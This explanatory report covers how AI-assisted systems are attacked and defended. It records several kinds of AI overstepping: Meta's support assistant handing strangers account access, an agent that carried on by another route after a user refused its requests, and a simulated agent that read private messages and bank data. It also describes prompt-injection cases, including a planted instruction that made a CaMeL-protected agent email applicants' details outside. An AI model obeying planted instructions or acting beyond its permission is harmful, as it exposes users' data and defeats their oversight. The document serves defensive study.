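A fixed rule that limited the model's authority worked better. Any alert with a risk score of 0.9 or more went straight to an analyst, and the model could close a lower-scoring alert only if it reported at least 90 per cent confidence. The rule sent 80 per cent of the detected attacks to analysts whatever the model concluded. The model wrongly closed none of the 25 attacks it was left to judge, and an attacker who adapted to the system got none of seven attacks past it.

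Those numbers are too small to be very reassuring, since none in seven is consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 35 per cent. In three further simulations, the model closed four attacks. The complete system found 61 per cent of attacks in the first simulations, with 5.8 false alarms a day, but only 17 per cent when the attacks were of types that Canale had kept out of its tuning.

### Faces that the camera never saw

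Face verification compares a live image with a stored one, often after a "liveness" check that a real person is present. The software can analyse only the images it receives, and an attacker who controls the phone can replace the camera's feed with a prepared video.

The best-known case in MITRE ATLAS concerns the tax office in Shanghai. Starting in 2018, two people used a hijacked camera feed to fool its face verification and enter the local government's tax system. They set up a shell company and sent invoices through the system to supposed clients, collecting $77 million from people who trusted the invoices because they came from an official source.

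Generative models have made suitable videos easier to produce. In 2024, researchers at iProov, which sells face verification, showed they could feed face-swapped images into a mobile identity check and pass both the face match and the liveness check. The same year, Cato Networks found criminals selling ProKYC, a tool that creates false identity documents and matching selfie videos for opening accounts at cryptocurrency exchanges. These cases show that the method works on some systems and that criminals see a market for it. MITRE ATLAS records both but gives no success rate for either, so they are not enough to estimate how often a given identity check would fail.

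A better face model would not stop all of these attacks, because the video may contain a convincing likeness of the right person. A provider can instead try to verify that the images came from the device's real camera. This check has to run on a device the attacker may control, so it makes the attack harder but not impossible.

### An AI support tool that gave strangers access

In 2026 an AI-assisted support tool at Meta, meant to help users who had lost access to their accounts, let strangers into other people's Instagram accounts. Krebs on Security (2026) describes a video from pro-Iran hackers in which someone asks the assistant to link an account to a new email address. The assistant then sends that address a code that allows a password reset.

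Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, confirms that the system sent reset links to addresses that did not belong to the account holders. Meta says the tool "functioned as intended" and blames a bug in separate code, which should have compared the new address with the one on file. Strangers could then log in to accounts without two-factor authentication, a second check such as a code from the owner's phone.

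Meta reported that the breach affected 20,225 people, according to the Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026). The breach began on 17 April, and Meta discovered it 44 days later, on 31 May. In its letter, Meta called the Nebraska count an upper limit because some of the people who reset their passwords may have been the accounts' real owners. The total is probably an upper limit for the same reason. The intruders could access private messages and contact details, but Meta did not know what they had read.

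Meta's account and the video are compatible. An assistant passed on a request from someone not entitled to make it, and no other part of the system blocked it. The incident is a confirmed case of an AI support system giving attackers access, but the attackers did not need an adversarial example. Comparing two email addresses should be left to a few lines of ordinary code, because the result then does not depend on how persuasive the request is.

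The Decoder's *Hackers hijacked high-profile Instagram accounts by simply asking Meta's AI chatbot* repeats a claim by the website The CyberSec Guru that some attackers also passed an automated identity check with selfie videos made from the victims' public photographs. Meta's letter does not mention this.

### Making evasion harder

In adversarial training, developers alter malicious inputs as an attacker would, label the results as malicious and train the classifier on them. As with training against hidden instructions, an attacker can look for alterations that the training examples don't cover. ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, recommended the method in *Securing Machine Learning Algorithms* (2021), but warned that nobody had validated such controls in depth and that some reduce performance. Even a small loss can matter, since in the example of 200,000 emails, a rise of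 0.1 percentage points in the false alarm rate would block 198 more genuine messages a year.

Several detectors can catch more attacks than one if they fail on different inputs. If two filters each miss 10 per cent of malicious emails independently, only 1 per cent, or 20 out of 2,000, get past both. If the filters share the same weakness, 200 may still get through. Adding filters can also increase false alarms. Two filters that each wrongly block 1 per cent of the 198,000 genuine emails could together block about 3,940, compared with 1,980 for one.

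There is some evidence that when one kind of detector fails, another can still work. When MalConv failed on the unfamiliar harmless programs, a second model that used structural features of the files still caught 99.2 per cent of the malware. MITRE ATLAS records phishing pages on which real attackers had altered company logos. The model that looked for imitated brands missed these pages, but other parts of the same commercial product flagged them. After the Cylance case, the CERT Coordination Center recommended that companies keep conventional rules and signatures and also scan files at the mail server or web proxy. Two products that rely on similar neural networks and training data would offer less protection than two different kinds of detector.

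Limiting repeated attempts helps most when the attacker has to use the real system, as with face verification. If an impostor has a 1 per cent chance of passing on each independent try, the chance of success is about 3 per cent with three tries and 63 per cent with 100. A limit of three would lock out one genuine user in 1,000 if each of their attempts failed 10 per cent of the time, and the company would need another safe way to let those people in. A limit does little against an attacker with a copy of the model, so a supplier should also keep exact scores out of email headers and other places outsiders can read. Administrators would then have to look up the scores in an internal log when investigating a wrongly blocked message.

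Suppliers need to guard against false feedback before it reaches the training data. A supplier can limit how much one account's reports count, though this achieves little if the attacker can create accounts freely. Human reviewers can reject reports that call an obvious fraud legitimate. Reviewing 1,000 reports a month at 30 seconds each takes more than eight hours, so it makes sense to start with reports that come from new accounts or contradict a very high score. The supplier can also test each retrained filter on a fixed collection of malicious emails before releasing it. If the new version lets through messages that the old one stopped, somebody should examine the latest reports. The test will miss a change that affects only types of email missing from the collection.

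## Why people and software agents act on false outputs

In the formula for expected disclosures, *a* is the share of exploitable false outputs that a person or agent acts on. For a person, *a* depends largely on how trustworthy an answer looks and how hard it is to check. For an agent, *a* is close to one unless the model or the software around it blocks the action.

### One answer instead of a list

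An answer engine gives the clerk a single number, without the competing search results that might have made her doubt it. The answer's tone doesn't help her judge it either, because a model can state an invented number as smoothly as one it copied from the supplier's site.

A clerk may also trust an AI assistant's answers because her employer has approved it. But the IT department might have approved it because the contract protects the company's data, which is not evidence that the answers are right.

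Many AI answers link to their sources, but people rarely open the links. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) uses the March 2025 browsing records of 900 US adults. When a Google results page included an AI summary, they clicked a link in the summary in 1 per cent of visits. They clicked an ordinary result in 8 per cent of those visits, compared with 15 per cent of visits to pages without a summary.

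The summary may not account for the whole difference between 8 and 15 per cent, because Google shows summaries more often for questions and long searches, which may need fewer clicks anyway. The 1 per cent figure covers every kind of search, including trivia not worth checking. A clerk about to send account details might take more care, but a company can't assume that she will open a link just because it is there.

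Other research also suggests that AI answers discourage checking. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Kim and colleagues in which people answering medical questions checked facts significantly less when they had access to AI.

### Automation bias and wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other evidence contradicts it. The clerk shows this bias if she rings the number the assistant gave her even though the supplier's last invoice, on her desk, lists a different one. If she has no other number to compare it with, her mistake is not looking for one. Reminding her to pay attention might help in the first case, but in the second it would help more to show her the number on file.

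*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) uses the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. In its first study, 359 people attempted seven short reasoning puzzles, and about two-thirds of the participants could consult a chatbot. The researchers had secretly instructed the chatbot to answer some of the puzzles incorrectly. Participants who consulted it on those puzzles followed the wrong answer 79.8 per cent of the time.

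That figure overstates the chatbot's influence, because participants consulted it on only 52.8 per cent of the puzzles where it would mislead them. They therefore followed wrong advice on about 42 per cent of those puzzles. The wrong answer was also the intuitive one, so some people would have given it without help. Participants with no chatbot solved 45.8 per cent of the puzzles, while those with a misleading one solved 31.5 per cent. Wrong advice therefore reduced the share of puzzles solved by about 14 percentage points. Overall, people with access to the chatbot were more confident in their answers, although about half of its advice was wrong.

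Time pressure made little difference. In a second study, participants who consulted the chatbot followed its wrong answers 72.3 per cent of the time with a 30-second limit and 74.6 per cent without one. Shaw and Nave's pooled analysis did find more surrender under time pressure, but the published shares imply a rise of only about four percentage points.

### Warnings, feedback and a good record

In the third experiment of *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), 420 psychology students answered questions about science, logic and probability, each with two possible answers. An AI assistant then gave them advice on five of the questions. The last was one that the student had answered correctly and with great confidence, and the assistant always recommended the wrong answer.

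After a conversation of up to five minutes with the assistant, 42 per cent of students switched to the wrong answer, compared with 17 per cent when the assistant sent only a one-line message naming that answer. The experiment also varied whether the assistant's first four pieces of advice were right or wrong, and whether students learned the correct answer after each one.

| Earlier advice | Students learned the correct answers | Persuaded by conversation | Persuaded by one line |
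|---|---|---|---|
| All right | Yes | 67% | 25% |
| All wrong | Yes | 21% | 6% |
| All right | No | 38% | 19% |
| All wrong | No | 48% | 16% |

Students who learned the correct answers became much more sceptical of an assistant that had been wrong. Without that feedback, the assistant's record made no reliable difference to how sceptical they were. Office workers often don't get such feedback. If a clerk enters her password on a fake billing portal, the page can show a temporary error or redirect her to the real site, and she may never find out that the address was false.

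In the first row, students were easiest to mislead when they had seen for themselves that the assistant's earlier advice was right. A company's employees may therefore be more likely to act on a planted supplier number if their assistant has given them correct ones for a year.

A planted telephone number would probably mislead people less often than the conversations did, because the researchers had told the model to argue for the wrong answer as persuasively as it could. The one-line message is closer to the clerk's case, but students received it about questions they felt sure about, whereas the clerk asks because she doesn't know. In an earlier experiment, Jones and colleagues chose final questions that students were unsure about and gave the students no feedback. The students adopted the assistant's answer about 89 per cent of the time, with no significant difference between true and false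 answers.

The instructions for the conversations warned students that the advisor might be wrong and told them to think critically. The experiments had no comparison group without the warning, so they can't show how much it helped, but they do show that many people remain open to persuasion after a general warning.

### The lost "I don't know"

A company would often like the clerk to recognise that she doesn't know the number and needs to find out. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether access to AI affects how willing people are to admit they don't know. Across five experiments, 3,132 people were asked about small visual details in films and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that their AI model nearly always got wrong.

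In the second experiment, people without AI declined 44 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent for those who could consult it. In a later experiment, average reported confidence rose from 29.6 to 75.9 out of 100 when AI was available, while the share of correct answers fell from 28 to 10 per cent.

Financial incentives helped a little. In the fourth experiment, some participants gained ten cents for each right answer and lost ten cents for each wrong one. Among participants with access to AI, those with these incentives consulted it less and declined to answer 8 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent for those without them. People without AI who faced the same incentives declined 41 per cent of the time.

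In the last experiment, people saw the advice without asking for it, as they do with search summaries. They declined 1 per cent of the time, compared with 35 per cent without advice. Telling staff not to consult a chatbot about supplier details would therefore leave some of the risk in place if their search engine shows an answer anyway.

Explanations are not a reliable remedy. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), richer explanations made people more likely to follow advice without making them better at telling good advice from bad. They followed correct advice more often (77.4 per cent, compared with 67.8 per cent) but rejected wrong advice less often (35.4 per cent, compared with 43.8 per cent).

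Expertise gives some protection. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with members of the public on decisions about tutoring. When the AI's suggestion was wrong and came without an explanation, the tutors were wrong 66.0 per cent of the time and the public 75.5 per cent. An experienced accounts clerk may similarly notice an odd payment request, but she can't tell from experience whether an unfamiliar telephone number is genuine.

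None of these experiments measured whether people disclosed a password or followed a false link. Participants solved puzzles or answered questions, and a wrong answer cost them a few cents at most. The results show that people often accept wrong advice, but they don't give a value of *a* for a finance department.

### Agents that act with nobody present

An agent can act on a false output without anyone believing it. Before an agent opens a web address or installs a package, the program running it usually checks that the request is correctly formatted and that the agent has permission. Neither check establishes that the address belongs to the intended supplier.

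Secrets can leak in the same way, as when the build system sent its access key to an invented address. If the software around an agent attaches a stored key to every request without restricting the key to the real address, a request to a false address exposes the key even if the model never processed it. An agent that processes 500 invoices overnight could repeat the mistake 500 times before staff arrive.

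The model could in principle recognise a suspicious address and refuse to open it. *MalURLBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models do this. A domain's owner can add a famous brand's name or a claim to be an official service before or after the domain, and the address still leads to the owner's server.

The benchmark has 61,845 disguised addresses, built from known malicious sites. They cover ten scenarios, including parcel tracking, job searches and customer service. The researchers put each address in a short message that recommended the site and asked 12 models to rate the risk. An attack counted as successful if the model accepted the address. Attack success rates ranged from 32.9 per cent against GPT-3.5 Turbo to 99.9 per cent against Mixtral 8x7B.

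The lower figure includes the effect of rewriting the addresses. When a model resisted nearly all the addresses in a scenario, the researchers rewrote them for up to ten rounds, until more succeeded. Before this, GPT-3.5 Turbo accepted only about 14 per cent, according to the published scores. The figure after rewriting is a realistic estimate for an attacker who can practise on the model, while 14 per cent is closer to what a careless attacker would achieve.

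Several features affected the results:

- **Wording.** Addresses containing a recommendation succeeded 71.5 per cent of the time, and those imitating a known site 60.9 per cent.
- **Scenario.** The rate was highest for weather information, at 82.9 per cent. Models were more cautious about food deliveries and parcels, perhaps because those involve payments and home addresses.
- **Length.** Disguises placed before the domain worked better when they were no more than about 20 characters long. The length of anything after the domain made no difference.
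- **Domain ending.** Newer endings such as .link and .art had higher success rates than .com or .net.
- **Model size.** Larger models tended to resist better, but this comparison covers only six models, from different developers.

Kong and colleagues' results are evidence against their own suggestion that attackers could succeed more often by registering domains with older endings, because those endings appear more often in models' training data.

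*MalURLBench* tests whether models accept disguised addresses, not whether an attacker completes a theft. The researchers judged success from the model's written reply. They separately confirmed that a web agent could open three of the sites, chosen because they contained only advertisements. Most of the models tested are old, and none is among the flagship models of autumn 2026. Current models may accept disguised addresses much less often, but confirming that would require a new test.

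### Whether users or systems should check

One proposed remedy is to teach users to verify AI outputs. Shaw and Nave regard uncritical use of AI as a challenge for education and design, and the best evidence for this remedy comes from their third study. They paid some participants for correct answers and immediately told them whether each answer was right. These participants rejected wrong advice 42.3 per cent of the time, compared with 20.0 per cent for the other participants.

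That is a large improvement, but the group still followed wrong advice more than half the time. The improvement also depended on conditions that are rare in ordinary work. A company could recreate those conditions with drills in which staff receive a false supplier number and learn straight away whether they should have trusted it. The experiments with feedback suggest that this might work better than a general warning, though they did not test security training.

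Others argue that the system has to do the checking. Gal Moyal of Noma Security told Security Magazine that AI products should validate who owns a domain before recommending it as a login page. J Stephen Kowski of SlashNext wanted these products to check links before users see them. Both work for security companies, but the amount of checking involved supports their argument.

Suppose a firm's staff ask 1,000 questions about login pages and spend two minutes checking each answer. They would spend more than 33 hours and, at the rate in Netcraft's 2026 test, find about 17 answers with a malicious link. Few companies would pay for that, and few employees would still be checking carefully after several hundred correct answers. It is more realistic to check only before sending confidential data or changing a payment. If 50 of the answers led to one of those actions, checking them would take less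 than two hours.

Automatic checks have their own weaknesses. *MalURLBench* shows that general models can be poor at judging an address by its appearance. Kong and colleagues trained a small model as a separate filter. Training reduced the success rate of disguised addresses by an average of 81 percentage points, but the filter still accepted 61 per cent of those about music and 70 per cent of those about weather. The paper gives no false-alarm rate, so the filter might also block many genuine sites. Comparing an address with the supplier's entry in a register avoids these problems, but only for suppliers that have an entry.

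### Approval fatigue

Many agents ask the user to confirm an action before they carry it out, which leaves the checking to a person. Approval fatigue is the habit of accepting such requests because they come so often. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) found that commercial agents rely heavily on user approval, and cautions that this makes people more likely to ignore warnings or grant too much access. Often the only alternative is review by another model, which the user may have little control over.

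*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files. In 80, the user had let actions run without approval, which the paper attributes to the hundreds of approval prompts a session can otherwise involve. In 31, the approval prompt contained too little information for the user to make a decision. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine whatever the script contains. All the reports describe problems, so they can't be used to estimate how often approval works.

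Frequent approvals can also mislead software that learns from them. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, notes that people may approve repeatedly because they are tired or have a deadline, not because they trust the agent more. A system that treats those approvals as preferences would then ask less often about actions that users had been approving without reading the requests. Refusing a request may not stop the agent either. One practitioner described refusing several requests, after which the agent continued the task another way.

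Fatigue does not fully explain why people approve actions they never asked for. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised a simulated agent for a day of errands. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages. People who had to approve every action allowed 40.3 per cent of these seven. The session took about 11 minutes, hardly long enough for severe fatigue.

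Some of the approvals were understandable. The most popular of the seven actions was a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which 88 per cent allowed. The approval rate for the other six actions was about 32 per cent. But 12 of the 34 people in this group let the agent read their recent bank transactions, and 12 let it read private messages. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to a disclosure, although the data was fictional and no attacker was trying to get it.

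Fewer prompts did not make people more careful. Another group set rules beforehand for which actions, such as spending money, the agent could take always, never or only with permission. They received an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, yet approved 66.8 per cent of the excessive actions they were asked about. They had required permission in 81 per cent of their rules, so the agent still referred most decisions to them. The comparison is imperfect, because each person's rules determined which prompts appeared.

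In a third group, a model reviewed each action and flagged doubtful ones for the user to decide. It flagged all seven excessive actions, but users approved 46.1 per cent of them. Blocking every flagged action would have stopped all seven, but also three of the 11 actions that the errands required. Blocking some required actions might be acceptable for an agent that can send out supplier records, but very irritating to users of one that books taxis.

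Companies can reduce permission prompts by confining an agent to a sandbox, a restricted environment where it can act without asking. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's report that sandboxing cut these prompts in its coding tool by 84 per cent. The benefit depends on setting the boundary correctly, because nobody reviews what the agent does inside it.

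The remaining prompts should at least give users enough information to judge the action. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends showing whether an action can be undone, with stronger warnings when it can't. Sending data to an outsider can't be undone. Better wording also has limits, because Yan's prompts already described the data, recipient or amount in plain language. A company would be unwise to rely on a clerk's approval alone to protect its supplier records from an agent.

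## Limiting what a false output can release

Injection detectors, package allowlists and checks on training data each guard against one way of corrupting an output. Other controls limit what a clerk or her agent can release when an output is wrong, whatever the cause.

### Five disclosures a year

Suppose a company's staff put 10,000 questions a year to an answer engine. In its 2026 test, Netcraft found a malicious link in 1.7 per cent of answers. The other two rates here are invented: staff act on 10 per cent of those answers, and 30 per cent of those actions release data or access. The formula for expected disclosures then gives

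10,000 × 1.7% × 10% × 30% = 5.1

or about five disclosures a year. Of the 10,000 answers, 170 contain a malicious link and staff act on 17.

| Change | Expected disclosures a year | Chance of a year with none |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.1 | 0.6% |
| Any one factor halved | 2.55 | 8% |
| A control stops 90% of false links | 0.51 | 60% |
| Both | 0.26 | 77% |

The last column assumes that disclosures happen independently and at a steady rate. Because the factors multiply, halving any one of them has the same effect, so a company can start with whichever is cheapest to halve.

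The 90 per cent control looks much better, but the calculation assumes that it stops convincing links as often as crude ones. If it mostly removes links that staff would have ignored, it prevents far fewer disclosures than calculated. Staff may also become more trusting when they see fewer bad links. If *a* doubled to 20 per cent, the company would have about one disclosure a year instead of one every two years.

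The 1.7 per cent is a poor estimate for lookups in general, because Netcraft asked only about the login pages of large banks and retailers, which fraudsters often imitate. If 1,000 of the 10,000 questions were about logins and the rate for the rest were 0.1 per cent (another invented figure), staff would see 26 bad answers and the company would expect 0.8 disclosures. But the rate for an obscure supplier's support number could be well above 1.7 per cent.

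Rates also vary with the wording of the prompt and the system used. About 0.6 per cent of the addresses in Unit 42's study were confirmed as malicious, compared with 0.28 per cent of the links in Netcraft's test, but Unit 42 used different models and prompts designed to draw out bad addresses. A company would learn more by asking its own assistant a few hundred of its staff's questions and checking the answers.

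### Contact details and call-backs

If staff look up contact details and login pages in the supplier register instead of asking the assistant, N falls for the questions where a false answer does the most damage. Someone has to verify each entry when the company takes on a supplier and whenever the entry changes. Staff will return to the assistant if the entries are often out of date.

A fraudster may also ask the company to change an entry. In a call-back, the clerk ends the conversation and rings the number already on file before she accepts new bank details or sends records to a new address. This lowers *a*, because the fraudster needs control of the supplier's telephone line as well as a false output. The call would expose a false address whether it came from a hallucination, a planted page or a forged letter. At ten minutes each, 600 call-backs a year would take 100 hours.

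The check works only if the clerk uses a channel separate from the one that supplied the claim. If she rings the number in the assistant's answer or in the email's signature, she may reach the fraudster. The check also fails if the supplier's receptionist confirms the change without looking it up, or if the clerk skips the call because the request seems urgent.

### Passwords, passkeys and the customer file

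Some banks used to show each customer a personal message or picture at login, which a fake site would lack. Netcraft notes that these displays have mostly disappeared and are a weak defence, because users often don't notice when they are missing.

A password manager checks the site's domain automatically. It stores the domain with the password and offers to fill in the password only on that domain. It offers nothing on a phantom domain, which lowers *d*. But the clerk can still copy the password by hand, and she may do so without much thought if the password manager sometimes fails to offer it on genuine sites too.

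A passkey takes away that option. When the clerk registers one with a supplier's billing portal, her device creates two mathematically linked keys for the portal's domain. The portal receives the public key, and the private key stays in her passkey software. Each login then works as follows:

1. The portal sends a random number.
2. The browser checks which domain the page came from and lets it request only keys that belong to that domain.
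3. The passkey software asks the clerk for a fingerprint or PIN, then signs the random number with the private key.
4. The portal verifies the signature with the public key.

On a fake domain, the software finds no key to use. The fraudster could fetch a random number from the real portal and pass it on, but the browser still wouldn't use the real portal's key on the fake page. The clerk never sees the private key, so she can't type it in even if the page has convinced her.

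Passkeys take some effort to set up, and the portal has to support them. Their usual weak point is account recovery. If the portal still accepts a password, or sends a reset link to anyone who gives a convincing explanation, a fraudster can bypass the passkey. A remote-control program on the clerk's machine could also use a session she has already opened.

A passkey only proves a clerk's identity to a website, so it doesn't stop her from giving customer data to an impostor. When she rings a false support number, she is already logged in to her company's system and can read out a customer's file without using the passkey again. She can upload the file to a fake page in the same way. A call-back could prevent both disclosures, because it checks who will receive the data.

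### A second approver

If a payment needs a second person's approval, the clerk's mistake releases nothing until that person agrees, so *d* falls. The same rule can cover new access rights, changes to a supplier's bank details and exports of many records at once. Each approval takes the approver's time and delays the work, and a very small firm may have nobody suitable except the owner.

Requiring a second person to approve an action adds little unless that person has separate evidence, such as the signed contract. Approval fatigue is a reason to reserve this rule for actions the company can't reverse. The rule also doesn't stop a clerk from disclosing a record over the telephone, unless the clerk needed approval to open it.

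### Limiting what an agent can reach

Least privilege means giving a person or program only the access a task requires. In *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026) point out that the same text can be harmless in an isolated chatbot and dangerous in an agent that can write to a database. An agent handling one invoice query needs only that supplier's record, not the other 1,999 in the ledger.

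The formula counts disclosures regardless of their size, so least privilege may shrink each disclosure from 2,000 records to one without changing the count. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes a related design, AirGapAgent, which limits the private data supplied to a conversation. Somebody has to work out what every task needs, and if the limits are too tight, tasks fail and staff ask for temporary broad access. Even perfect limits leave some risk, because an agent that sends account statements to suppliers needs both the statements and a way to send them.

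*Bounded Agents* (2026) tests limits on the authority that agents pass to one another. Its test inserts the attacker's request to a tool directly, rather than relying on an attack to make the model produce it. This is a good way to test a control that is meant to work regardless of what corrupted the model. With simulated human approval, the limits reduced the share of tasks completed by 8.6 percentage points.

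Short-lived credentials limit how long a stolen key works. For example, a build system could receive a key that expires after 15 minutes, so a thief who finds it in a log the next day can't use it. The company needs a reliable service to issue the keys, and long jobs may fail when one expires. An attacker can still use a key before it expires, as the operator of the fake postal marketplace could with one-time passwords, and any data copied in that time stays in the attacker's hands.

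An allowlist for outgoing requests lets an agent contact only approved servers. It would stop an agent from sending account details to a phantom domain, an address from a planted page or a server named in a hidden instruction. A company can apply a similar rule to the program that displays answers, so that it doesn't load outside images or open links automatically. In EchoLeak, data left through this kind of automatic request. These measures suit an agent that deals with 50 known suppliers but would severely limit one that researches new suppliers on the open web. Users can still click a link that the program doesn't open automatically.

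### How an approved service carries data out

An outgoing allowlist usually checks which server receives a request, but many servers hold accounts for millions of customers. Suppose the clerk's company approves a file-sharing service because staff use it every day, and a fraudster opens an account there. If a false output leads the agent to upload the ledger to the fraudster's folder, the request goes to an approved domain over an encrypted connection, and the allowlist lets it through.

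Services for email, online forms and program code create the same problem. Some approved services also fetch other web addresses on a user's behalf, for example to show a preview, and may pass on any data in the address. Limiting an agent to reading pages doesn't fully solve this, because the address it requests can contain data.

The company can narrow the rule from the whole service to its own account, so that the agent can upload only to the company's folders. It can also replace general web access with a tool that does one job, such as sending a statement to an address in the supplier register. Not every service lets customers restrict accounts this way, and each special tool takes time to write and maintain. An attacker may also find a permitted folder that the company shares with outsiders.

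### Separating the model that reads from the model that acts

The three conditions for theft are hard to avoid when an agent has to read strangers' emails and answer them with private data. Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed dividing the work between two models. A privileged model plans the task and may use tools but never reads untrusted text, which is handled by a quarantined model that has no tools.

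CaMeL, short for Capabilities for Machine Learning, develops this idea. Debenedetti and colleagues published it in 2025, and Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, welcomed it after two and a half years of "alarmingly little progress". Suppose the clerk asks her agent to send a supplier the statement it requested in its latest email:

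1. The privileged model sees only the clerk's request and the descriptions of the available tools. It writes a short program that fetches the email, finds out which month's statement the supplier wants, fetches that statement and sends it.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It stores the email as a variable without showing it to the privileged model.
3. The quarantined model reads the email and returns the month. It can't add a step to the program.
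4. The interpreter labels every value. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), the labels record where a value came from and who may read it. A value calculated from others inherits their restrictions.
5. Before each use of a tool, the interpreter compares the labels with the company's policies. If a policy forbids the action, the interpreter can block it or ask the user, as TechSpot explains.

If the email contains an instruction to send every supplier's account details to a stranger, nothing in the program carries it out. At worst, the email can cause step 3 to produce the wrong month.

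But if the program also takes the recipient's address from the email, the fraudster can change the address without changing the steps. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) uses an altered recipient as an example of why the labels are needed. They allow a policy to block the statement from being sent to anyone not entitled to read it. Fixing the steps in advance therefore stops an outsider from adding actions, but only the policies protect the data used in a permitted action.

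### CaMeL's results and cost

Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, reran CaMeL on the banking tasks of AgentDojo, a standard test of prompt injection. Pairing the 16 tasks with nine attacks gives 144 combinations. In 97 of them, the attack needs an action that the program for the user's task would never contain. The other 47 are harder to stop, and the last column counts only those.

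| Model | Policies | Harmless tasks completed | Harder attacks stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Off | 66.7% | 141 of 141 |
| GPT-5.2 | On | 37.5% | 134 of 134 |
| MiMo-v2.5 | Off | 70.8% | 138 of 141 |
| MiMo-v2.5 | On | 37.5% | 141 of 141 |

Each task ran three times, and some runs under attack didn't finish. With only 16 tasks, the true completion rates could be far from those in the table, but Garby and colleagues report a similar result from a separate test. With its policies enabled, CaMeL completed seven of 21 tasks on AgentDojo's messaging suite. A company could recover some of the lost tasks by having the interpreter ask the user instead of refusing, but this risks approval fatigue.

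CaMeL reduces task completion even when it enforces no policies. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, tested it on industrial maintenance tasks shared by several agents. It lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Most failures occurred because the privileged model's program was fixed before any data arrived. An ordinary agent that finds an unexpected gap in the records can look elsewhere, but CaMeL can do so only if its program already includes that step.

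Running costs rise as well. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that, on the median AgentDojo task with GPT-4o as the model, CaMeL used 2.82 times as much input text and produced 2.73 times as much output as an undefended agent.

The security a company gains in return depends on its model. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that attacks succeeded 12.9 per cent of the time without CaMeL and 0.2 per cent with it. Nearly all of that improvement came from two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, against which attacks had succeeded 36.1 and 24.6 per cent of the time. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without CaMeL, but the researchers rightly do not call the model immune, because the test used a fixed set of attacks and a determined attacker would adapt.

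### Where the separation fails

When one agent gives work to another, text from an outsider can again be treated as an instruction. Peters-Gill and colleagues planted an instruction in a database of job applicants, then asked a group of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, to send a summary of the applicants to a colleague named Julie. The coordinating agent did not obey the planted instruction, but it pasted the summary into its request to the agent that sends messages. That agent's privileged model treated the whole request, including the planted instruction, as coming from its user, and also emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

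The researchers' remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives each agent separate inputs for instructions and data. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output, and the data never reaches the receiving agent's privileged model. No attack succeeded in their tests, but the share of maintenance tasks completed fell by a further 3.2 points on average. Their proof covers agents arranged in a simple hierarchy, not agents that share a memory or message one another freely.

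The labels can also miss a leak when a program reveals a secret through a step it skips, as Garby and colleagues describe. Suppose a program assumes that a customer is rich and corrects this only if the balance is low. For a high balance, the correction never runs, so CaMeL doesn't mark the assumption as depending on the balance. An email based on that assumption can then be sent, revealing that the balance is high.

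The RANDORI agent runs on an interpreter with a machine-checked proof that rules out this kind of leak. Its programs can explicitly approve specific untrusted data for use. On the banking test, RANDORI completed about as many tasks as CaMeL running without policies, and it resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks.

In both failures, the user had asked the agent to pay a bill according to a text file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents, so the agent carried out the user's request with false details. CaMeL's developers found the same case in their tests and placed it outside the threats their system addresses. Tracking where a bill came from can't establish that it is genuine, so a clerk who asks an agent to pay whatever an invoice says still needs to check the account number against the one on file.

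CaMeL also treats its privileged model and tool descriptions as trusted. If the privileged model generates a false address for a supplier, or a poisoned tool description contains an instruction to include bank details, the false information enters the program as trusted material. Only a policy on who may receive the data could then prevent the disclosure. CaMeL was designed to protect against instructions in outside text and gives less protection against hallucinations and backdoors.

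Agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen are harder to protect, because the privileged model has to plan without seeing the screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the model write a program with many branches for what might appear on screen. Their system kept up to 57 per cent of the performance of leading models, but an attacker could still choose which branch the program followed. In one test, an advertisement disguised as a cookie notice led the agent to click through to a malicious site, because the program already included a step for dismissing cookie notices.

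Better engineering will recover some of the lost usefulness. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) finds a limit to what rearranging agents can achieve, and concludes that systems also need safe ways to release restricted data on purpose.

### Approving the exact request

*SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026) assumes a stronger attacker, who may control the whole agent. Such an agent may fabricate requests or change a recipient after approval. This assumption covers backdoors and invented addresses as well as hidden instructions.

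When the agent reads an invoice, a gateway keeps the original and gives the agent a reference number and a short summary, such as the supplier, the amount and the due date. The agent uses these to plan. To send the invoice, it proposes an action, and a policy engine approves or rejects the complete request, including the recipient. A separate program, the only one that can send email, checks that the request still matches the approval exactly. If it does, the program replaces the reference number with the invoice and sends the email.

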